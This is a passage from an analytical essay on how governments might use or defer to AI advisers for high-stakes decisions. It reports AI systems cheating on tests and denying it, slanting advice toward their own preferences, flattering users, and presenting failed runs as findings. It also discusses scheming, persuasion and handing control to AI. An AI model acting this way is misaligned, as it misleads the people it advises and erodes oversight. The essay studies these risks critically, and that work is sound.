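| The official always prevails | 70% |
| The official overrides at the rates Berger and colleagues found | 78% |
| The official overrides 30% of the time at random | 84% |
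| A second human breaks the tie | 87% |
| The AI always prevails | 90% |
| The official overrides only when the AI is wrong | 97% |

With an AI this good, a tie-breaker beats the AI alone only if each human is right more than 75% of the time. The rule does better than ordinary advice when the AI is right but about 12 percentage points worse when the AI is wrong, which matters for rare disasters. People who have already reached the right answer tend to stick to it when the AI disagrees, whereas a second person often makes the same mistake as the AI. A ministry that feared one catastrophic approval more than many needless refusals could instead refuse whenever the official and the AI disagreed. With the same figures, it would approve only 3% of dangerous applications but refuse 37% of safe ones.

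### Losing the skill

All of these arrangements rely on people who can still judge a case themselves. Deskilling is the loss of that ability through reliance on a machine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied it at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 procedures. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% a few months afterwards.

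That is a fall of about a fifth, and it happened quickly. But this was not a randomised trial, and the patients might have changed too. The clinics' doctors also did more procedures in total once the AI arrived, which might have tired them. The result is a serious warning about deskilling in one visual task, and other researchers need to repeat it.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests the effect depends on how people use the machine. Berger and colleagues cite research showing that people who follow GPS directions learn their surroundings more slowly and with more errors. They also report early studies in which students who relied too heavily on AI learned less. Other studies found benefits when people used AI intermittently or tried to solve the problem themselves first. The chess players' experience fits this, since they had to think when they got an alert but could stop thinking when they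 got a recommended move. Requiring everyone to answer before seeing the advice would give them some regular practice.

Deskilling also makes it harder for the official to improve on the AI by overriding it. If her accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, she has to override wrong advice six times as often as right advice to do better than the same AI, instead of 3.9 times. Ministers have few successor applications to practise on, so they would have to learn from ordinary permits, which are the cases a ministry is most likely to automate. They could then face the hardest decision with less experience than their predecessors had.

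### Decisions without an answer key

The experiments on diagnoses, loans and fact-checking all relied on some record of the right answer, but even such records can be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer, and found the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12. Flawed official answers could therefore account for part of the small advantage that people seemed to add to the newer model.

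Peer review, in which scientists judge each other's papers, is closer to what ministers do. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate about 3,400 conference papers on ten aspects, such as novelty and soundness, and then added human ratings for only some of them. With 20–30% of the human ratings, their method predicted the final review scores about as well as it did with all of them. This could save reviewers a lot of work. But the method treats human judgements as the truth, so it measures how well the system reproduces what reviewers think. If the reviewers all undervalue a strange but important paper, a system that matches them perfectly will undervalue it too.

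Ministers deciding on the successor application would get too little feedback to estimate a and b, or even how accurate their adviser is on this kind of question. If the adviser is right 90% of the time and they are right 70%, they should rarely overrule it, but if it is right only 60% of the time, they should usually trust themselves. An adviser that is excellent at everything the ministry can test could be at either level on this question. It could also be deliberately misleading them, which the override calculation does not take into account.

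When ministers disagree about values, an experiment may also have no right answer to score their decisions against. Better advice could help each minister see what follows from their values, but counting correct answers would not measure this.

The experiments are still useful for the parts of the decision that have answers. A ministry can check whether a cited test supports a claim, whether the code does what the company says, or whether last year's forecasts about similar systems came true. It can plant errors in practice files and measure how often ministers catch them with and without the adviser. The results would show which way of presenting advice suits its own people.

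## How an adviser can lead its user astray

Suppose a minister asks an AI adviser whether the successor system is safe, and the adviser wrongly answers yes. It might have told her what she wanted to hear, if her questions showed that she hoped to approve the application. It might have guessed, with no good evidence either way. It might favour approval because that serves its own aims or those of the company that built it. Or it might have reasoned sincerely from a mistaken view of which risks are worth taking. The minister would read much the same answer in each case, but a remedy for one cause can be useless against another.

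### Flattery

Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting flattery "sycophancy." *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews early tests in which larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. In a recent study of advice about personal relationships, AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

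Flattery seems to do less damage to decisions than most experts expect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people choices such as how to invest money or whether to support a public policy. Each person first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. On average, the chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. Of 249 researchers who tried to predict the result, 82% had expected people to move further apart.

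This is probably because even slanted advice contained some useful information, and people who expect flattery discount it. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more flattering, it brought people together less but still didn't drive them apart. However, the tasks were short and the stakes modest. If the adviser omits three objections from a briefing on the successor system, one of them may be the one that should have settled the matter.

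Evidence is mixed on whether language models are becoming more flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no upward trend. But according to the Russian magazine TechInsider, a Stanford study found that models' tendency to agree with users had grown. The same study found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them. The two studies may have measured different things.

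An adviser that flatters a minister would give her arguments on both sides, but somewhat more for the side she favors. Consulting a second adviser probably wouldn't help, since models from many companies flatter their users. A better check, which takes almost no effort, is to ask the same adviser twice, once as a supporter of approval and once as an opponent. If its assessment of the evidence changes, it is flattering her.

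### Guessing

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

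Suppose two advisers each know 60% of the facts a minister asks for. The first guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, and the second on 4%. About 28% of the answers she gets from the first will be wrong, compared with less than 3% from the second. A high rate of guessing does less harm in a model that knows more, because it has fewer occasions to guess. Even so, an adviser that often admits ignorance may serve a minister better than one that knows slightly more but guesses when it doesn't know.

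If an adviser invented a date or a test result, the user would see a precise statement in the same tone as the true ones. A second adviser is most useful for catching this kind of error, because two models will rarely invent the same detail. Both may still repeat an error that was common in their training text.

An adviser that has learned to say "I don't know" about obscure facts might still confidently give a percentage for a question with no recorded answer, such as how likely the successor system's fifth generation is to stay aligned. A second adviser might give a similar figure for equally poor reasons.

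### An aim of its own, or its owner's

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five leading models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Each model's preferences were consistent across two ways of measuring them. The researchers then asked the models to advise simulated users on donations, including some users whose priorities matched the model's preferences and some whose priorities did not. All five models gave advice that favoured their own preferences without being told to.

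The same models showed no sign of putting less effort into complex tasks because of those preferences, and results on a simple question-answering test were mixed. The slant appeared most clearly in their advice. An adviser can therefore favour one side before anybody tries to corrupt it, though this is far from plotting against the user.

Asking the adviser about its behaviour may not help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it. A minister who asks an adviser whether it is being honest should therefore not put much weight on a yes.

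An adviser can also mislead its user to serve its owner's interests. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started putting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment, where users could easily notice them. A company that wanted a minister to approve its successor system would more likely have its adviser mention a reassuring test first and a worrying one on page 40. The briefing would look competent to the minister, and every sentence in it would be true. A second adviser could catch the bias if it came from a company with different interests and had access to the same files.

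### How far persuasion could move a minister

An adviser with a hidden aim is more dangerous the better it is at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win cash prizes. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a conversation about something else, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. When the goal was to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI raised donations by 21 pence, while professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm raised them by 7.

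The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. The advantage depended on the number of claims, whether or not they were accurate, and people who heard more false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

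Among people the researchers contacted again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is less comforting for a hard decision, because a minister only has to be persuaded on the day of the vote.

AI persuasion looks much weaker in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some voters, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support for the policy by about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. Among people who had used a normal chatbot for the eight weeks, one openly persuasive conversation at the end moved support by 21 points.

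Forty per cent of the people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, although the researchers had added features to encourage economic topics. Those who did see it usually got a few sentences in a conversation about something else. They also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did and were less willing to recommend it.

This fits the pattern outside the laboratory. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reviews the studies in which AI is more persuasive than people and finds no evidence of this happening in real campaigns. But a minister deciding on the successor application will ask her adviser about it for weeks, so the adviser won't lack openings, which was the main obstacle in the experiment.

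A smaller test by Velez and colleagues resembles her position more closely. They told people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to praise it to some users and give others a balanced view. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The covert arguments about basic income had shifted opinion by 0.03, and the open conversation by 0.36. The comparison is rough because the issues differ, but an adviser that slants its answers on the topic being discussed probably has several times the influence of one that waits for a chance to bring a topic up.

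Ministers do have advantages over these participants. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Nobody can inspect 37 claims in a 15-minute chat. A ministry with a staff and a few weeks could check most of them, but this helps only if the minister waits for the results before making up her mind.

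### Sincere advice and mistaken values

An adviser could avoid all of these faults and still lead its user to a terrible decision. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, has argued this for years. In 2019 he called it the argument from philosophical difficulty.

One argument starts from the claim that a good long-term future depends on answering philosophical questions that people find very hard. Ministers might have to decide how much the interests of future generations count, or whether a digital mind can suffer. People have some reliable moral instincts, but these formed in familiar conditions. An image classifier trained only on daytime photographs may fail at night, and human values could fail similarly when AI offers choices nobody has faced before. An adviser might cause this just by giving people new powers faster than they can think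 about how to use them.

Even an honest adviser may give its user an argument about what to do that persuades them both but contains an error neither can detect. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but philosophical arguments have no such test. The risk grows if developers train models to produce arguments that people find convincing, because a convincing argument would earn the same reward whether or not it was correct.

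For the same reason, AI's success in mathematics is poor evidence of its competence in philosophy. Developers can let a model attempt a million math problems and reward the solutions that pass a check, but they have no such check for whether a one-in-fifty risk of extinction is ever acceptable. An AI system that has solved a Millennium Problem might reason about ethics no better than a clever undergraduate but sound much more authoritative.

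Dai described five possible solutions. People could solve the important philosophical problems first and build the answers into AI. They could solve metaphilosophy, by coming to understand good philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical proof, and build that in. An AI system could learn to do philosophy from humans. Humanity could agree to halt technological progress sometime after AI arrives and reflect for a very long time. Or AI systems could defer to their users, enough of whom would care about getting the philosophy right. The last two made him slightly more hopeful, but he expected competition, poor coordination and human weakness to spoil most attempts at any of the five.

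Dai has since written, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, and that comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics suggest this could take at least several decades. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, he discussed whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence must lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, maths and science, as well as "illegible problems", crucial issues that hardly anyone has noticed. A ministry can't ask its adviser to check for those problems, because it doesn't know they exist.

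Little direct evidence shows whether ability carries over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. Tadepalli suggests that persuasion offers a rare test, because it is a vague skill whose real effects people can observe. AI persuades people very well in studies but has shown no visible effect outside them. This supports Dai's claim only weakly, because the basic income experiment suggests that a lack of opportunities to persuade limits AI more than a lack of skill does.

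Some critics doubt that there is a correct way to do philosophy, any more than there is a correct favourite food. If they are right, the adviser can't be mistaken in the way Dai fears. But somebody's way of reasoning would still settle the question, and people would have even less reason to leave it to a machine. A more practical criticism is that requiring a complete theory of philosophical reasoning first could justify almost any delay and do great harm to people whom AI might help now.

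The minister would see an argument that seemed good and might well be the best she had read on the subject. A second adviser is less likely to catch this failure than any of the other failures, because it would have learned philosophy from much the same books and nobody could have corrected either adviser's mistakes during training.

### The merger offer

Dai developed this point in an exchange with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had described a way to build AI systems that defer to human judgement. In his example, a trading partner proposes to your AI that the two sides merge their AI systems and share resources. The partner offers a new design and argues that it is safer and more efficient and that it divides control fairly. The partner adds that your bargaining power is falling with every second you wait.

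Your AI finds no obvious flaw, but it isn't sure that you would think the deal fair after long reflection, or that the new design would preserve your values. It doesn't know how to evaluate several of the arguments, so it asks you, but it also warns you not to read them, because a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might corrupt your judgement. You still have no good way to decide, even though your adviser has been honest and done everything right.

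Christiano replied that Dai was combining two separate problems. One is the danger that handing civilisation to AI systems will permanently distort human values, which he thought was the largest existential risk. The other is that better philosophy would improve decisions in the short term. He argued that people can deal with the first by staying in control, in a plain sense that needs no deep theory, and return to the hard questions later. He compared the AI to an employee who is bad at philosophy but thinks a hundred times faster than the boss, and who can still bring philosophical questions to the boss and act on rough guesses in the meantime. The harm from those guesses depends on how much the answers matter before people have had time to reflect.

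Dai wondered how an employee who is bad at philosophy would recognise a philosophical question. He also expected to face a stream of such questions under time pressure, and feared that one wrong answer would cost him control. Christiano suggested that people could give much of their guidance during training, before the pressure began. He thought that if an AI system couldn't learn from that guidance, any other approach would struggle too. Christiano liked the merger example, and said he had not thought of bargaining as a way for bad philosophy to put people at a competitive disadvantage.

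In a later discussion, Dai imagined someone telling an AI to convert Christiano to an ideology through what looked like normal conversation. Christiano thought recognising manipulation takes about as much sophistication as producing it, so an equally capable AI on his side could warn him. He would also postpone shared moral deliberation until the most dangerous period was over. But he worried that people would keep arguing online anyway and not ask their AI systems to protect them.

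His reply is strongest for decisions that people can reconsider. If the ministers refuse the successor application for a year, they can spend that year thinking about future generations, though some patients may die waiting for a cure. If they approve it and lose control of what follows, they may be unable to reconsider. So the reply gives them a reason to favour reversible options. But it doesn't settle how much delay is worth, which is a question about values that they have to answer now. They may also depend on the adviser to tell them which options are reversible.

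### Many governments, few models

A slanted adviser is more dangerous the more people it advises. ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users by 2026, and many governments could end up relying on the same few models. A slant that is unlikely to change any particular person's mind could still change the result of a close election or parliamentary vote.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access would not solve this. If every party has the most persuasive AI, power may pass to the companies that supply it, since they decide which positions their models will argue for. Persuasiveness also varies between models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models from four companies and found that they outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive. A government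 that switches models could therefore unintentionally increase its adviser's influence over its ministers.

If everyone relies on one model, they also make the same mistakes, which is sometimes better and sometimes worse than making different ones. Suppose 20 governments receive similar applications with the same fatal flaw. Each follows its adviser, which has a 5% chance of missing the flaw. If they all use one model that gives everyone the same answer, there is a 5% chance that all 20 approve and a 95% chance that none does. If they use 20 models with independent errors, it is almost impossible for all of the models to miss the flaw, but there is a 64% chance that at least one does.

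Variety among advisers is therefore more dangerous when a single approval could be catastrophic for everyone, unless the governments agree that all will stop if any adviser objects. Variety is safer when the harm is gradual and other countries could notice it and object. The harm from a mistaken moral argument is probably like this at first. If every cabinet hears the same argument for discounting future generations, the disagreement that might have exposed its flaw never arises.

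### Rivals, debates and records

Consulting rival advisers is the simplest remedy. Suppose two advisers are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they will be wrong in only 1.2% of the cases where they agree. If half of each adviser's errors come from a shared source, such as a misleading file, that rises to 5.8%. The rivals should therefore come from different companies, and at least one of them should be able to request new tests.

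A rival can also undo some of the harm afterwards. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had misled them than after it had corrected a falsehood. But later corrections reversed the harm. Models told to provide only accurate information were much worse at promoting conspiracies, though an owner with something to hide would not give that instruction.

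Debate is a more structured version of the same idea. Two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, in the hope that it is easier to expose a falsehood than to defend one. The conspiracy experiment gives this hope mixed support. Truth had no consistent advantage on average, but arguments against the conspiracies produced more of the large changes of mind. The finding that people respond to the number of claims, accurate or not, suggests that a debater could sway a human judge by making many false ones. A ministry could limit each side to a few short claims and have its staff check them before the next round.

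A debate might also help because a rival adviser can raise objections that a minister wouldn't bother to type. In Tomaino's studies, described in *From People to Prompts* (2026), people who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, because they thought it could not change its mind, and so it persuaded them more. But debate offers little protection against the failure that worries Dai, because neither adviser can point out an error that both miss. It might even make a bad philosophical argument more convincing, because the argument would appear to have withstood serious criticism.

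Published accuracy records are most effective at discouraging guessing, because buyers can compare the rates that Artificial Analysis publishes, which gives companies a reason to improve them. Records can also reveal slanted advice. Velez and colleagues propose independent audits that ask chatbots the same questions repeatedly, because covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Auditors could test a ministry's adviser the same way, changing only the applicant's name or the user's apparent opinion.

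An adviser with a hidden aim could pass such audits if it recognised them, or if it was honest about everything except the one application that mattered to that aim. A good record is also more likely to mislead ministers about values than to help them, because nobody has been able to check whether the adviser's views on values are right.

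## The case for letting AI systems decide

An AI adviser that flatters or deceives does harm by influencing the minister who listens to it. If the government let an AI system grant or refuse the successor application itself, the system would have nobody to flatter or persuade. But the minister could no longer reject its judgment if it had a hidden aim or a mistaken view about values.

Two arguments favour handing hard decisions to AI systems. One is that AI could decide better than people, so a handoff is something to aim for. The other is that people who insist on deciding everything themselves will fall behind rivals who don't, so a careful handoff may be their least bad option.

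### Why AI might be the better judge

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that handing decisions to AI is desirable because AI could surpass people in virtue, ability and speed. Evolution produced human character without any moral aim, but developers can train a model to be honest and compassionate, so there may be no particular limit to how good its character could become. A superintelligent system could also answer difficult factual questions correctly, such as which new technologies would let a small group threaten everybody. During very fast technological progress, some decisions might have to be made faster than any human can think.

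Bentham's Bulldog would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to hold the office. This seems to overrate today's systems. They give sensible answers to most moral questions, but in the UK's tests, leading models slanted their advice and mostly would not admit to cheating. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that developers could eventually train an AI with a much better character than most people. That is plausible, but it leaves open how anyone would know they had succeeded.

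The AI systems in this plan would study moral arguments and change their priorities when an argument was good enough, rather than simply apply the values of 2026. Nearly every past society practised systematic discrimination or routine torture, and it would be surprising if the present one made no comparable mistake. Most people have never thought about whether the suffering of wild animals matters, for example, and they might ignore the suffering of digital minds too. Advice might not correct such mistakes, since people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it.

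With powerful technology, a mistake about values could have enormous consequences. Philosophers disagree, for instance, about when it is good to create additional people. Under totalism, a population is better if its total welfare is higher. Under critical-level theories, an extra life is an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, and a civilisation can create either 1,000 people with a welfare of 5 or 100 people with a welfare of 20. Under totalism, the larger group is better, by 5,000 to 2,000. Under the critical-level theory, the larger group has a value of −5,000 and the smaller one +1,000. A civilisation that efficiently carried out the wrong theory could therefore lose most of what it might have achieved, or leave things worse than if it had done nothing.

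Bentham's Bulldog thinks reflective AI would have a reasonable chance of finding the right moral theory if there is one. If there isn't, the AI should act on a compromise, like one reached by a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after careful thought. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future guided by this compromise would be less than a tenth as valuable as the best possible future, and that a future without any such guidance would be less than a tenth as valuable as the compromise future.

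Whether a gamble on AI is worth taking depends heavily on these guesses. On a scale where ruin is zero and the best possible future is 100, if people deciding for themselves would reach only 1, it would be worth accepting a 98% chance of ruin for a 2% chance of the best future. If they would reach 50, the gamble would need better than even odds. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't propose such a gamble, but somebody who believed the guesses and was in a hurry might. Most people would object that ruin is much worse than a disappointing future, because it kills everybody now alive.

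Bentham's Bulldog compares using a human veto as a safeguard to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The override calculation supports this comparison on average, but the results of chess games show who the beginner is, and there are no such results for judgements about what matters. A veto could also be worthwhile if it stopped one irreversible mistake, even if it made most decisions slightly worse.

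### Six conditions

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most critical decisions only to AI systems that met six conditions. The essay suggests ways to check alignment, philosophical aptitude and practical competence, and the table adds fairly obvious checks for the other three conditions.

| Condition | What the AI systems would have to show | How somebody could check |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | No hidden aims | Watch how they behave in important situations where they could misbehave, or examine their internal workings |
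| Philosophical aptitude | Real interest in moral truth, including some views that people don't hold | Survey professional philosophers and design tests of philosophy |
| No lock-in | Willingness to change their values for good reasons | Give them good and bad arguments and see which ones change their minds |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | Ask the same question many times in different words |
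| Intelligence | Immense superiority to people, before they take over most decisions | Grade their work on real tasks by the standard for human experts |
| Testing | Good low-stakes decisions, then a period of helping people with high-stakes ones | Let them run a company |

Coherence and intelligence are the easiest properties to check in an AI system. Alignment is much harder, because a system with hidden aims would behave well whenever it suspected a test, and nobody can yet reliably infer a model's aims from its internal workings. Philosophers could judge whether a system argues well, but they disagree about which conclusions are right. If a system held moral views that nobody else holds, they might not be able to tell whether it had discovered something or was misaligned.

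The conditions are also in tension. If a ministry tested a system's values in March and the system then revised them through reflection, as the plan requires, by December it could be acting on values that nobody had tested. The ministry would have to test how the system revises its values as well as the values it currently holds, but philosophy offers no set of known correct answers to test against.

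Bentham's Bulldog replies that people can hand over more as their confidence grows, and that in 500 years they will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. That may be true, but it doesn't help a government that has to answer within weeks. More usefully, the essay notes that even a gradual handoff includes definite steps, such as giving AI systems control of the legal system. A law letting an AI system decide successor applications would be another such step, and a parliament could demand evidence on all six conditions before passing it.

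### Deferring because rivals will

Ryan Greenblatt starts from a more pessimistic premise in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). By deference he means letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building better successors, dealing with outside dangers and choosing the strategy. This is roughly the successor application, with AI systems also replacing the ministers.

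Greenblatt argues that as AI improves, refusing to defer to it becomes uncompetitive because people become the bottleneck, as in Gwern's argument about human review. AI systems might run more than 30 times faster than people, so a developer whose staff insisted on understanding every step might be too slow to deal with a rival's misaligned AI or a new biological weapon.

He hopes that deference could improve with each generation of AI systems, in what he calls a "Basin of Good Deference". The first systems would only need to be aligned and wise enough to make the next generation more aligned, wiser and more competent, and so on. Suppose the first generation makes a serious misjudgement in 1% of its important decisions. After ten generations, that rate will be about 0.1% if each generation cuts it by a fifth, but about 6% if each raises it by a fifth. So a small difference in how well each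 generation prepares the next could determine whether the process ends safely or in disaster.

Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but thinks it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to get into. He tentatively estimates a greater than 90% chance that AI systems would manage the risks if they got a good start, even with only about a month's lead over rivals. Getting that start is difficult because making the next generation trustworthy is an open-ended task, and people could not check much of the work. Greenblatt also assumes that developers have separately dealt with scheming, in which a system pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own aims. He considers this a large part of the problem, so his estimate does not apply to a handoff from today's position.

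He would defer to systems about as capable as the best human experts, only a little above the minimum the job requires. More capable systems are probably more likely to scheme, and they are harder for people to oversee. Waiting for them would also use up time that the first trusted systems could spend on safety. Those first systems could decide later whether to build something more capable, after doing far more analysis than people could in the same period.

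Extra speed might add little, because people would still need time to prepare the handoff. Suppose preparation takes 90 days and the first job would take people a year. AI systems working 20 times faster than people would finish the job 108 days from now, and systems working 500 times faster would finish it in 91. This argument is weaker for larger jobs. If the job would take people ten years, the slower systems would finish in about 273 days and the faster ones in about 97.

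Bentham's Bulldog would wait until AI is immensely superior to humans and then let it settle the deepest questions of value. Greenblatt wants almost the opposite. He would hand over technical and strategic work much earlier but keep humans in control of long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth and how to use the resources of space. The AI systems would continue to accept correction from a human-run group or institution.

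That division seems sensible, because people are least able to check an AI system's answers on questions of value and usually have the least need to hurry with them. But some urgent strategic choices also settle questions of value. For example, a system that decides how large a risk to run to stay ahead of a rival is also deciding how much weight to give the lives at risk.

Greenblatt says that deferring to AI systems in a rush would pose huge risks and that having more time would be much better. His argument for deferring applies if nobody can get that time. Suppose deferring carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, while refusing to defer as rivals race ahead carries 40%. Deferring is then the better option. But if a treaty to slow everyone down would reduce the risk to 10%, governments should put most of their effort into the treaty. A company may be unable to slow the race, but the government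 of a large country has some power to do so.

### How aligned is aligned enough?

People routinely delegate to others who don't quite share their aims. A financial adviser charges fees the client would rather not pay, and a doctor spends less time on a case than the patient would like. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when it is rational to delegate to an AI. In their model, this depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its aims match those of the person delegating, and which choices it gets to make (its reach).

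In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. The box is worth 2 on average, so she opens it. Bob can look in a different box first, which tells him one amount that hers does not contain. If he has the same aims as Alice, he leaves her box shut only when he has ruled out the 8, and delegating to him earns her 2.33 on average.

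Now suppose Bob's aims differ from Alice's. Half the time, opening the box is worth 4 more to him than to her, and half the time it is worth 3 less. He will sometimes open a box he should leave shut, or fail to open one he should. Alice's average falls to 1.92, so she should decide for herself even though Bob knows more.

A second example shows the benefit of having access to more options. Alice faces three boxes with average values of 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the last one shut and earns (2 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.67 per box. Bob has the same information and aims, but he also has access to boxes worth 2.5 and 5. He earns (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5, or 1.9 per box. Even if he kept 1 from every box for himself, Alice would get 0.9 per box, more than she earns alone. Letting Bob decide can therefore benefit Alice even if he is not perfectly aligned with her.

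Sharing Alice's aims exactly isn't sufficient either. If Bob's two extra boxes were worthless, he would average only 0.4 per box. A wider reach can also be dangerous, because AI systems may have options that people lack, including sophisticated manipulation. If Bob's reach added a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 2,000 on each box, his average would fall from 1.9 to −0.1, and Alice might see hundreds of good results before she found out.

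Herrmann and colleagues prove that being willing to delegate every possible decision to an AI requires near-perfect alignment. Roughly, if the AI would rank any two options the wrong way round, the person delegating should keep the choice between them. Delegating a particular kind of decision is much easier to justify, because that depends on how well the AI does on average across the cases that are likely to come up. By this reasoning, a government could let AI decide routine permits but decide the successor application itself.

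The proof doesn't refute Bentham's Bulldog, who compares AI with people on the decisions civilisation will face, not on every decision anyone could invent. But nobody can list those decisions in advance, and a few could outweigh all the others. The model also assumes the agent has stable beliefs and aims. Current AI systems often lack these, as experiments on nuclear crises show.

### AI systems in charge of firms and research

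Bentham's Bulldog suggests running a company as a low-stakes test, and researchers have tried this in simulation. In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) had eight models run rival firms in the same market for 500 simulated days. Each firm started with $500,000. The models set prices, bought stock, advertised and paid for research, and could revise their plans every seven days. They saw their own accounts but had only public or noisy information about their rivals.

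Only three of the eight models made money on average. GPT-6 Astra gained about $117,000, GPT-5.6 Sol about $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max about $8,000. Across the main experiment, 16 of 216 firms went bankrupt. A fixed rule that used no AI model lost $47,000 but still did better than the other five models. The researchers had chosen that rule by testing candidates in 75 simulated markets, which a government facing an unprecedented decision could not do.

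The two best models also had different effects on the other firms. Yan and colleagues replaced each model with the fixed rule and reran the market. Compared with the rule, Sol improved its own firm's result by $132,000 but made the other seven firms worse off by a combined $221,000. Astra improved its own firm's result by $116,000 and its rivals' combined result by $350,000. An owner who looked only at their own firm's profits would consider the two models about equally good. A government that judged an AI decision-maker only by its own country's results could similarly overlook the effects on other countries.

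AI models have also struggled to run shops. *RetailBench* (2026) reports the longest-lasting run for each model, and even in these runs only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept their shops going for the whole period. Both earned far less than a near-ideal policy would have. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, avoided bankruptcy in all 24 of its main runs in *CEO Arena*, which suggests that survival alone may soon stop being much of a test.

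Research work is closer to what a ministry's experts do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from their own jobs at the research group Epoch AI and graded the results as they would an employee's. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

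In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

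Systems with these scores are already useful to somebody who can find and fix their mistakes. Nobody does that for an AI system that decides alone, so the missing 18% matters more than it would in an assistant. But progress is fast. Hong and colleagues had to drop one chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

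### AI systems in nuclear crises

AI working alone has outscored doctors at diagnosis, but a diagnosis usually has a right answer that people can check later. Nuclear crises are more like the successor application, because the stakes are enormous and the decision can't be repeated. No government has proposed letting AI make the decisions in one, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use. Researchers test models on such crises partly because AI may shape the options leaders see.

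Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. In the half about escalation, the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and some of the wording, and asked every question five times.

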